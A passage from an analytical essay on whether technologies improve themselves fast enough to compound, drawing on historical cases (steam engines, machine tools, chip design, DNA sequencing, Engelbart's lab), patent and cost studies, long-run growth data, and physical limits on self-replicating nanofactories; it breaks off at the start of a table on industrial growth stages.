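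Steam engine efficiency doubled at a rate of about once a century between 1712 and 1769, once every five years from then until 1778, and once every 40 years until the 1840s. The burst between 1769 and 1778 looks a little faster than it was, because the 1769 figure is for an average engine and the 1778 figure is for a new one. Even with a generous allowance for this, no faster burst followed. This may be partly because Watt's patent discouraged rival designs until 1800.

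A more basic weakness was that the engines that most needed improvement were outside the loop. Fuel was nearly free at a coal mine, so halving an engine's consumption did little to make coal cheaper. The savings were much larger in Cornwall, where coal had to be shipped in and was expensive, but the mines there produced tin and copper. Cornish engineers made steam power far more efficient, which helped the coal and iron industries only later and indirectly.

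According to *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010), the incentive to build engines also came partly from Britain's unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines that burned fuel. A boom in foreign trade had raised wages and helped London grow from about 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. As the city grew, firewood and charcoal became so expensive that people turned to coal. This demand increased the number of mines that Newcomen's engine could drain.

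The number of engines grew more steadily than their efficiency. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, cites estimates of nearly 40,000 horsepower in England in 1800 and about 2.07 million in Britain in 1870. The two figures use somewhat different measures, but together they suggest a doubling about every 12 years. Coal mines used some 500,000 horsepower of the 1870 total, so about a quarter of stationary steam power went straight back into producing coal. Bottomley argues that the total is too low, because government returns missed many factories, in which case the share going to coal was smaller. (Economists still disagree about how much steam contributed to national growth.)

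A quarter is a substantial share, but it measures how much power went into the loop, not how much each new engine improved on the last. More coal and iron made existing kinds of engine cheaper to build and run. Designing a better kind required experiments by people like Smeaton and Watt, and cheaper coal didn't speed up their thinking.

### Machines that make machines

Wilkinson's boring mill was an early machine tool, a powered machine that cuts metal to shape. Since machine tools are made of metal, their makers can use them to build better ones. Around 1800 the engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes for cutting accurate screws. The accuracy of such a lathe depends on the screw that moves its cutting tool, so he could use a better screw to build a lathe that cut better screws.

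However, a lathe copies the errors of its own screw into each new one, so a skilled person had to find and correct those errors to make more accurate screws. This worked well. By the 1850s, some 80 years after Boulton was pleased with an error the thickness of a shilling, Joseph Whitworth had a measuring machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

In the United States, machine tools also improved through a wider loop that included their customers. The economist Nathan Rosenberg described this loop in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold very different products, but they all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A toolmaker that solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next.

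A few examples show how this worked:

- **Firearms.** In 1845 Stephen Fitch built a turret lathe to make screws for army pistols. It held several cutting tools in a rotating block, so the worker could use one after another without stopping to change them. Other industries that needed large numbers of small parts later adopted it.
- **Drills for muskets.** During the Civil War, workers at a Rhode Island gun factory were filing the spiral grooves of their drills by hand. The firm of Brown & Sharpe built a milling machine to cut the grooves, and found that it could also cut gears and many other shapes.
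- **Sewing machines.** Brown & Sharpe also made sewing machines for another company and needed to finish their hardened steel parts accurately. This led to its universal grinding machine of 1876.
- **Cars.** Precision grinding later became essential for car engines. Charles Norton claimed that his grinding machine could finish a crankshaft in 15 minutes, a job that had taken five hours of turning, filing and polishing.

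People carried solutions between industries too. Henry Leland worked in gun factories and then at Brown & Sharpe before he founded Cadillac.

A machine shop could build itself an improved lathe in months, but the wider loop between toolmakers and the industries they supplied took decades. Sewing machines became a large industry in the 1850s, bicycles in the 1890s and cars after 1900. Toolmakers learned most when a new customer brought a new problem, and they could do little to make such customers appear sooner. They also benefited from advances in other fields. Around 1900 Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White developed a steel that could cut metal two to four times as fast as before. Existing machines were too weak to use it fully, so toolmakers had to redesign them.

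Nobody can measure the strength of this loop well. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, called the data problem formidable even for a simple count of the tools the industry made. A rough example suggests why the feedback stayed modest. If machining is 40 percent of the cost of building a lathe, and the rest is castings, assembly and design, machines that cut twice as fast make the next lathe only 20 percent cheaper.

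Rosenberg's account may also give specialist toolmakers too much credit. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, finds that many types of firm invented, made and sold machine tools between 1820 and 1930. The feedback loop would then have involved more than a single industry passing solutions to its customers, but that would not have made it faster.

### Designing chips on computers

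Computing has a more direct loop, since chip designers are among the most demanding users of computers. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and observes that the main customers in some computing markets are technologists.

Engineers drew Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, largely by hand. That was possible with 2,300 transistors, but nobody could draw a modern chip that way. Around 1980 researchers began to write silicon compilers, programs that turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout. Later programs chose the logic gates, placed and connected them, and checked the result. In the 1990s, Hall's program for designing microprocessors was part of this routine automation.

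Design software improved quickly, but chips grew faster. An industry roadmap from 1997 estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 percent a year, and the number that one engineer could design by 21 percent. At those rates, each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, the number an engineer could design rose by only about a third. Companies made up the difference by hiring more engineers, reusing old designs and filling much of each chip with memory, which repeats one small pattern.

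AI has extended this automation since the early 2020s. Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of design software, announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of chip designs with their AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Those tools mostly searched for better ways to place and connect the parts of a finished design. Nvidia trains models on its own circuit descriptions and engineering documents, which the software companies can't see, and uses those models for work its hardware engineers used to do.

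The best measurements from a real chip are still those for OpenAI's Jalapeño. Its matrix units shrank by 10 percent, and the units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once shrank by 8 percent. If those two kinds of unit filled half of the chip, the whole chip would be about 4.5 percent smaller. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, which doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry would gain that much in about seven weeks.

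A new architecture could bring larger gains, but the evidence for them is weaker. Architect Labs projects that its Redwood chip, if made with a Samsung manufacturing process, will deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as a small Nvidia computer for robots. So far Redwood runs only on a reprogrammable chip that imitates it. In most projects engineers still choose the architecture, set the goals and constraints, and decide what the chip is for.

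Computers also help in the factory. Many features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so software has to distort the pattern on the mask to get the right shape on the silicon. Nvidia reported in 2023 that its processors could do this calculation more than 40 times as fast as ordinary ones. That shortens the preparation of the mask but doesn't speed up the machine that prints the wafers.

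### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip research still came to need more people, even with all this help from computers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so part of the increase is spending on equipment.

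The pace of doubling stayed roughly constant while research effort rose 18-fold. If better chips alone had made researchers productive enough to offset diminishing returns, the extra researchers would have made progress accelerate. It did not, so the strength of the loop through better design tools alone must have been below one.

But the same figures show that the diminishing returns were fairly mild. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling in transistors therefore needed about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If machines did all the research, and twice as much computing power meant twice as many machine researchers, effort would grow by far more than 14 percent with each doubling. This is why Forethought could start from an r of about 5 for chip technology, even though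 many people cite the 18-fold increase in research effort as evidence against rapid change.

The estimate of 5 is probably too high. If design software made each researcher ten times as productive over the period, real research effort rose 180-fold rather than 18-fold, and the same calculation gives about 3. A value of 3 would still be well above the threshold, as long as the 40-year trend continues.

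Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a different objection, to an earlier draft that put the increase at 25-fold. Chips had become more than 30 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The commentary argues that it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more people than going from one to two, and that there is no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. That is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the comparison between doublings of research effort and doublings of chip density, which determines whether the loop can accelerate.

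Money closed most of the gap, because better chips sold well and the sales paid for more researchers and larger factories. The technical loop was slow as well as weak. Designing a chip, manufacturing it and installing it in the computers that help design its successor takes about two or three years, so the industry could have completed the loop only about 14 to 22 times between 1971 and 2014.

Manufacturing equipment often took much longer. Researchers began work on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, and factories first used it for mass production around 2019. Engineers had to build a powerful light source, nearly perfect mirrors and a vacuum chamber to hold them. Faster computers helped with the calculations, but engineers still had to get each prototype to work.

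### Reading DNA

The cost of reading DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing, but very unevenly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of reading a human genome at the sequencing centres it funded.

| Period | Cost of one genome | Average time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
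| October 2011 to January 2015 | $7,700 to $4,000 | 3.4 years |
| January to October 2015 | $4,000 to $1,200 | 5 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,200 to $525 | 5.3 years |

Anyone extrapolating from the four years to October 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than a dollar by 2017. The cost collapsed because the sequencing centres changed methods. Older machines read up to about a hundred fragments of DNA at a time, each in its own thin tube. The new ones fixed millions of fragments to a glass surface. An enzyme added one fluorescent letter to each fragment, a camera photographed the whole surface, and the cycle repeated.

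DNA sequencing helped improve one of the tools it relies on, the polymerase, an enzyme that cells use to copy their DNA. Natural polymerases handle the bulky fluorescent letters used in sequencing badly, so biochemists altered the enzymes and used sequencing to see which changes they had made. They also found new polymerases to modify by sequencing DNA from microbes that live in hot water.

The first human genome helped even more. The new machines read DNA in very short fragments, often only 35 letters long at first, and piecing together a genome from those alone would have been extremely difficult. With a finished genome for comparison, a computer only had to find where each fragment belonged. The Human Genome Project therefore made every later human genome much cheaper to read. But a gain of that size could happen only once, because a second reference genome adds far less than the first.

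Sequencing depended on advances in computing and digital cameras, which improved for reasons unrelated to biology. Cheaper genomes did little to improve processors or image sensors in return. There was also a feedback loop within biology, but it was small. An enzyme might take months to improve, and a new generation of sequencing machines took several years to reach laboratories.

The pauses had commercial causes as well as technical ones. By about 2012 one company, Illumina, dominated the market, and it had little reason to cut prices quickly. Costs dropped in 2015 after it released a machine for very large projects. In 2022, with several competitors entering the market, Ultima Genomics announced that it could sequence a genome for $100. That figure is not directly comparable with the institute's, which includes labour and equipment. By then many researchers were spending more on finding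 patients, preparing samples and interpreting the results than on sequencing, so another halving of the sequencing cost would have made little difference to them.

### Engelbart's plan

The engineers and biochemists in these cases mostly wanted to make better products, and any feedback was an added benefit. But Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, planned his feedback loop. In his report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to help people solve complex problems, starting with the people who would build the system.

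Engelbart wanted to help programmers first. It would be easy to tell whether a new tool helped them, because a program either works or it doesn't, and a computer can analyse program code more easily than English. Most importantly, the researchers would be programming all day. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan. Groups of four to six people would build tools for their own programming work and immediately use them to build the next ones. He advised them to work quickly and roughly, since each tool would change their ideas about what to build next, and to adopt more careful scientific methods only if a year or so passed without obvious gains.

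A second group would turn the laboratory's tools into systems for the outside world. In an imaginary demonstration in Engelbart's report, a researcher says that three people working together with such a system might be ten times as effective as three similar people without it.

Engelbart's team built much of what he described. In 1968 they showed about 1,000 computer professionals a mouse, linked documents, shared editing and video conferencing. Forty years later, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked how far people could reasonably have expected the team to go. Hanson had imagined a company that uses its own tools to improve them so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, and he thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone. Engelbart had the right technology, an unusually accurate idea of what it could do, and a skilled team that worked on it for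 years. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he expected the tools to keep improving one another.

In *Engelbart*, a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) gives two main reasons why the gains from Engelbart's tools did not compound. One is that the tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain and is hard to observe. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work that his tools could speed up, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Designing the next tool depends even more on this hidden thinking.

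The other reason is that one small laboratory produces very little of the progress it uses. Engelbart's team bought its computers from companies that didn't have his tools. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it depends on and becomes 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5 percent. It can sell or publish its tools, but then, roughly as happened with the mouse, the benefit spreads through the whole economy and the group gains no special lead.

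A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Engelbart's plan had essentially succeeded, but outside his laboratory. The reader argued that nobody could arrange the two billion transistors of a new processor without using current processors, so the computing industry as a whole was the self-improving tool. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's second reason, because the industry produces most of its own progress. But it leaves the first unanswered, because the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers despite its excellent tools, as one would expect if people still had to do most of the hard thinking.

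Yudkowsky allowed an exception for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work. Language models now do some of the work that Engelbart's software couldn't, including writing and correcting programs, so a laboratory that tried his plan today would start with a gain much larger than 2 percent. It would still have to buy chips and electricity. In a companion essay, Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory could remove much of this dependence by making its own computers and solar cells, but that self-sufficiency would come by degrees; a factory that makes 99 percent of its own parts still has to wait for deliveries of the rest, such as expensive chips.

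## Do the records of prices, patents and growth show compounding?

The records show that technologies help one another, but they seldom show progress that keeps accelerating. Patenting in one field predicts patenting in the fields that build on it, yet most technologies that get cheaper do so at a roughly steady rate. The main exceptions are computing, which improved faster than exponentially over the past century or so, and the world economy, whose growth sped up over thousands of years until about 1960.

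The histories of steam, machine tools, chips and DNA sequencing can't show how common strong feedback is, because people mostly write histories of technologies that succeeded. If a hundred technologies had helped to improve themselves and five had taken off, the histories would mostly cover those five. Larger records avoid some of this bias by covering dozens or hundreds of technologies, or everything a country produces. A loop strength above one would leave a different trace in each:

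| Record | Loop strength below one | Loop strength above one |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Growth in one field spreads to others, then dies away | Each round of growth leads to a larger one |
| Costs and performance | Doubling times settle down or lengthen | Doubling times keep shrinking |
| World economy | Growth stays steady or slows | Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger |

### Patents that build on other patents

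Patents cite earlier patents, so citations roughly show which fields draw on which. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million US patents to measure how often, and after how many years, each field cited the others between 1975 and 1994. They then used recent patenting in the cited fields to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004. Most citations stay within a field, but the main tests excluded these because a field that patents heavily may continue to do so for many reasons besides building on its own earlier patents.

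Fields with 10 percent more predicted patents had about 8 percent more actual patents, and the predictions explained 55 percent of the variation. That figure overstates how well the method predicts, because large fields tend to stay large. After allowing for each field's usual size and for national rises and falls in patenting, the predictions explained 14 percent. The effect was about as strong as before across 36 broad fields, but less than half as strong across 353 narrow ones.

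For example, the patent fields "Chemicals: Coating" and "Nuclear & X-rays" had similar numbers of patents in the decade to 1984. In each, about a quarter of the citations to other fields went to a single field. The field that coating relied on then grew much faster than the one that nuclear and X-rays relied on, and after 1995 coating grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-rays.

The results hold when any single field is removed, but they depend on including at least some computing and communications fields, so they may partly reflect the unusual influence of computers.

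*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) comes closer to measuring the strength of the whole network. It uses nearly 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. In its model, a field's output of new knowledge depends on its research effort and on the existing knowledge in the fields it cites, including its own. A single coefficient measures how much existing knowledge helps. If the coefficient were above 1, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers.

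The estimates are 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. At 0.94, doubling the knowledge in every field would raise the yearly output of new knowledge by 92 percent. That is slightly less than the 100 percent needed to keep the growth rate constant, so the growth rate would slowly fall unless research effort increased.

This looks very promising for automated research. If machines did the research, and research effort doubled whenever knowledge did, the extra effort would easily make up the shortfall. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier, the loop strength would be between 4 and 10.

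Those figures are probably much too high. Patents can double without doubling what the technology can do. The main equation also has no separate term for changes that affect every field at once, such as those in patent law. They make connected fields rise together, which pushes the coefficient towards 1.

The existence of links between fields is more certain than their strength. When Pichler and colleagues randomly rewired the network 1,000 times, the correlation between connected fields disappeared. They fitted the model to data up to 2002 and used it to forecast patenting through 2017. The model's errors were on average about 20 percentage points smaller than those of standard models that treated each field separately, but it did worse in more than a third of fields.

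Neither study directly tests whether influence returns to the field where it started. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for such cycles in worldwide patents from 1980 to 2011. They drew a link from one field to another if regions that specialised in the first later specialised in the second more often than chance would explain. In the early 1980s, fields that belonged to a closed cycle, or received links from one, accounted for about 10 percent of all patents. By the 2000s, such fields accounted for almost 80 percent.

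This suggests that feedback loops between technologies are common, but it doesn't show how strong they are, because the analysis treats each link as either present or absent. Growth may also have come first, since a field with many patents appears in more regions and its links are easier to detect.

Citations are an imperfect guide to influence. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) points out that patent law and examination procedures affect who cites whom, and instead uses the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts to map the links between technologies.

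### Most costs fall at a steady rate

Patents count inventions, while prices show whether the inventions made anything cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. The rates of change varied enormously:

| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
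| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| PVC plastic | −7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +14% | Cost rose |

The researchers then tested forecasts against past data. They took five yearly changes in cost at a time, assumed that the average rate would continue, and compared thousands of these forecasts with what happened. A model with a steady trend and random shocks, with some tendency for one year's shock to carry into the next, described the errors well without assuming that any technology was speeding up.

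This counts more against strong loops in technologies that improve quickly. With a loop strength of 1.1 and the same exponent of 0.6, each doubling takes about 4 percent less time than the last. A technology that started out doubling every two years would double every year after about 29 years, which would be easy to notice. But for solar panels, 20 years of data would show the halving time falling only from 7 years to about 6.3, and ordinary fluctuations would hide that. The method also updates its trend every year, so it would adjust to slow acceleration without revealing it.

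The sample has a milder form of the bias in the case histories. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs showed no clear fall. They also note that coal's inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Coal was part of one of the best-known feedback loops in history, yet it cost about as much in the 2010s as in 1890. Better mining machinery presumably did little more than offset the loss of the easiest seams.

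Costs may also fall through an economic loop, in which people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper and manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply as they produce more. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But when production grows exponentially, Wright's law also predicts a steady fall over time, so it is hard to tell whether costs depend on production or on time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on production are only slightly better than forecasts based on time.

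### Computing did speed up

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) found the clearest case of acceleration. In all six of its measures of storing, sending and calculating with data, doubling times shrank by more than chance would explain. Five of the measures go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation records, for example, start with mechanical calculators and continue through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

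A curve with steadily shrinking doubling times, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted the data better than an ordinary exponential. But so did two exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. A loop strength above one would produce steadily shrinking doubling times, while a single break might only mean that electronics improves faster than mechanical devices.

Nagy and colleagues could not choose between them. The later history of chips favours the break, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled at a roughly constant pace for four decades after 1971. Still, a century of evidence counts against expecting computing to improve at one fixed exponential rate forever. Farmer and Lafond themselves suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years.

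### Sudden jumps are mostly something else

A technology can also improve abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as a number of years of progress at the old rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

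Across 38 trends, ten events clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the trends had at least one such jump. That share is more like an upper limit than a typical rate, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four of the 50 technologies it considers would have a jump that large and clear, and suggests that even this may be too high.

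The causes of these jumps mostly had little to do with feedback. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The first non-stop crossing by aeroplane, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner's. Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy. Conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the conventional explosives of the time.

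A lasting change of pace would be better evidence of compounding. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press was invented. Books can spread ideas that lead to better presses, but the survey doesn't test whether this feedback caused the change, and a single change of pace doesn't show that growth kept accelerating.

Ship sizes show the danger of extending an accelerating curve. From the seventeenth century to the 1860s, the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship afloat in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and according to Grace, apparently nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

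### Steam was small for a long time

Strong compounding should eventually affect a whole economy. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam raised British output per worker. This method takes the growth in steam engines per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income, and adds the saving from cheaper steam power.

For example, a year's supply of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, after inflation. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over 40 years, that added about 0.05 percentage points to growth each year.

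In 1830, about 60 years after Watt's patent, steam engines supplied only about as much power as water did in Britain, and made up 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Steam's contribution to growth, including railways, peaked in the third quarter of the 19th century. Even then it was smaller than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications added to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990.

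Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed to growth, not how strongly it helped to improve itself. A working feedback loop can therefore be almost invisible in national statistics while the technology is still small. Stationary steam power, for example, doubled about every 12 years between 1800 and 1870, but it started from such a low level that it barely affected national growth for decades.

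The method also leaves out indirect benefits, such as factories moving to better locations. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have mattered later, so including them could increase steam's estimated effect only after 1850. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2004) finds that technology as a whole accounted for all of the acceleration in British output per worker, although steam's part was small. That fits gradual improvement in many technologies better than a powerful feedback loop around one of them.

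### Did growth accelerate for thousands of years?

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) makes the best-known argument for compounding in the whole economy. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. If the growth rate rises in proportion to population, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern for world output, whose growth rate rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

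Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on ancient population figures. Rising seas separated several populations at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, the largest landmass, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The theory predicts this ranking, but four regions are a tiny sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

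In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described the same history differently, as a few long periods of steady exponential growth. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes Hanson's estimate that world output doubled about every 15 years in the twentieth century, some 60 times faster than under farming, which implies that output then took about 900 years to double. On this account, growth changes pace rarely and abruptly. Hanson thought the industrial economy was still speeding up, towards a doubling time of about six years. Growth has since slowed, and at the recent rate of about 3 percent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double.

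Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to show that growth accelerated smoothly. Most population figures from before modern censuses are rough guesses, and a small change can alter the pattern. Kremer used about 4 million people for 10,000 BCE, 170 million for the year 1 and 610 million for 1700. On those figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 920 years in the second, which looks like acceleration. But other estimates for the year 1 are nearer 300 million. With that figure, the acceleration disappears, because the doubling times are about 1,600 and 1,660 years.

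The speed-up after 1700 doesn't depend on such guesses. Population grew from about 610 million in 1700 to 3 billion in 1960, doubling about every 110 years. Growth certainly became much faster, but it is unclear whether it had been accelerating all along or sped up mostly in one jump.

The case for accelerating growth doesn't depend on Kremer's exact model. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimates that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate of world output has risen in proportion to the economy's size raised to a power of about 0.55. Any power above zero means accelerating growth, and at 0.55 each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last. But the estimate relies on the disputed early figures. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. That seems about right, though the case for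 a few distinct jumps is at least as good.

### Why did the acceleration stop?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the population curve, partly as a joke, and found that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Slate Star Codex's *1960* observes that economic doubling times also shrank for most of history, on a trend that pointed to infinite growth around the early twenty-first century.

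People who think the loop was real usually say it broke when more output stopped leading to proportionally more people to have ideas. As Open Philanthropy describes, women in most of the world began having fewer children even as living standards rose. On this view, machines that did research could restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more of these machines.

Sceptics think the acceleration was temporary. The Industrial Revolution brought cheap energy, mass schooling and modern science, which people could adopt only once. After that, new ideas became harder to find, and growth slowed.

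Falling birth rates probably do not fully explain why growth did not keep accelerating after 1960, because the number of researchers kept rising much faster than the population. If growth rose in proportion to the number of people looking for ideas, it should have kept accelerating too. Kremer's simplest model therefore does not fit recent data, but a version with diminishing returns does. In that version, restoring the broken link would make growth accelerate only if the loop strength then exceeded one.

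## How sudden could the change be?

If the three technologies accelerated growth, the speed of the change would depend mostly on steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as experiments, mining and construction. Estimates for ordinary robots imply that physical production would take several years to reach the point of doubling every month. Nanofactories might grow much faster, but only if they had enough energy and raw material and could make nearly all their own parts.

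### When only the design gets faster

If a project takes nine years to design and one year to build and test, designing it a million times faster makes the whole project only ten times faster, because building and testing still take a year. Similarly, the catalyst described earlier still required a day in the laboratory.

Further gains have to come from the remaining year of building and testing. If that work also goes ten times faster, the project takes about five weeks, and if it goes a thousand times faster, about nine hours.

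The example slightly understates the benefit of faster thinking, because better design can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the year consists of six two-month rounds of building and testing a new version. If better designs work after two rounds, the project takes four months and is 30 times faster than at the start. But a physicist who thought a million times faster would still have to wait for a particle accelerator to produce enough collisions.

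### Smaller and more numerous experiments

Drexler gave two reasons why experiments would delay automated engineers less than one might expect. He thought exact parts would behave more predictably and so need fewer tests. He also expected nanofactories to build tiny experimental apparatus quickly and run many copies at once.

Smaller machines work faster. *Engines of Creation* compares a human arm with a molecular one about 50 million times shorter, which could move back and forth about 50 million times as often. By the same rule, apparatus a thousandth of the usual length would work about a thousand times faster. It would also take up a billionth of the volume, so a laboratory could run an enormous number of experiments at once.

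This reply works best for the parts of a nanofactory. A molecular bearing that turns a million times a second completes a billion turns in 17 minutes, so engineers could soon learn whether it wears out. These tests also matter most for the feedback loop, because they help improve the nanofactory itself.

Other tests are harder to shrink or divide. Air flows differently around a tiny wing than around a full-sized one, and a drug trial still needs patients. Running a million parts for an hour each would reveal many random faults, but not a chemical change that takes a year to appear.

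Exact parts also don't guarantee that the whole machine will work. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend much of their time looking for bugs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly cautious except on this point, where Drexler assumed that a broken component would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. A component that sometimes passed a faulty part to the next machine would be much harder to find.

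Neither of Drexler's replies gives much reason to expect faster work on the first nanofactory, because nobody can mass-produce tiny apparatus until something like a nanofactory exists. Progress could therefore be slow before that point even if it were very fast afterwards.

### A kilogram that doubles every day

Nanofactories could speed up construction by copying themselves. If one kilogram of nanofactory doubled every day, it would grow to a million tonnes in 30 days and about a billion tonnes in 40. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler describes a faster example, a microscopic replicator of a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if the copies also copied themselves, there would be more than 68 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though Drexler noted that the supply of chemicals would run out long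 before then.

Energy would probably limit the kilogram's growth within weeks. Suppose each new kilogram takes 50 megajoules to make, which is more than steel takes but less than aluminium. On the 30th day the factories would use about 310 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of the world's electricity. By the 34th day they would need more electricity than the world produces, and by the 40th they would need about 16 times humanity's current total power use.

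The factories could build their own solar collectors. If a square metre supplied 50 watts on average over day and night, each kilogram of factory would need about 12 square metres to double in a day. A collector that size would use up the entire kilogram even if it weighed only about as much per square metre as office paper. If doubling took a month, 0.4 square metres would be enough. Energy therefore doesn't rule out rapid copying, but it makes doubling times of weeks or months much more plausible than a single day.

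Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. With one doubling a day, each kilogram would give off about 600 watts, which would be easy to remove, but a doubling every 1,000 seconds would raise that to 50 kilowatts. Drexler recognised the problem and suggested making small parts first, away from the construction site, so that most of the heat would be released elsewhere.

Suppliers would also have to make and deliver feedstock fast enough to keep up. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes Drexler's 1992 design for a factory that turns a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product in about an hour. On the 40th day alone, the factories would need about 550 million tonnes of material, more than the world's plastics industry produces in a year. They could build chemical plants to make feedstock from air or rock, but those plants would also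 have to double every day.

Replicators can also wear out. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example in which each machine makes two copies per cycle. If every machine keeps going, there are nine after two cycles, but if each stops after its first two copies, there are seven. After ten cycles, there would be 59,049 machines in the first case and 2,047 in the second.

If the factories can't make even one of their parts, that could matter more than any of this. *Engines of Creation* compares such parts to the vitamins that rabbits can't make and have to get from food. Drexler's example is a robot factory that builds everything except its computer chips. Suppose chips make up 1 percent of the factories' weight, and suppliers can deliver ten tonnes of chips a day. The factories double daily for about 20 days, until they weigh 1,000 tonnes. After that they can add only 1,000 tonnes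 a day, so reaching a million tonnes takes nearly three years instead of a month.

A nanofactory might avoid this limit because its basic parts are atoms, which need no manufacturing. But it would have to assemble all its own components, including computers, pumps and tools, without outside help.

### Three stages of industrial growth

Physical production could also speed up before anyone builds a nanofactory. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast it could grow once AI can do the thinking, and expect three stages:

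| Stage | Estimated growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
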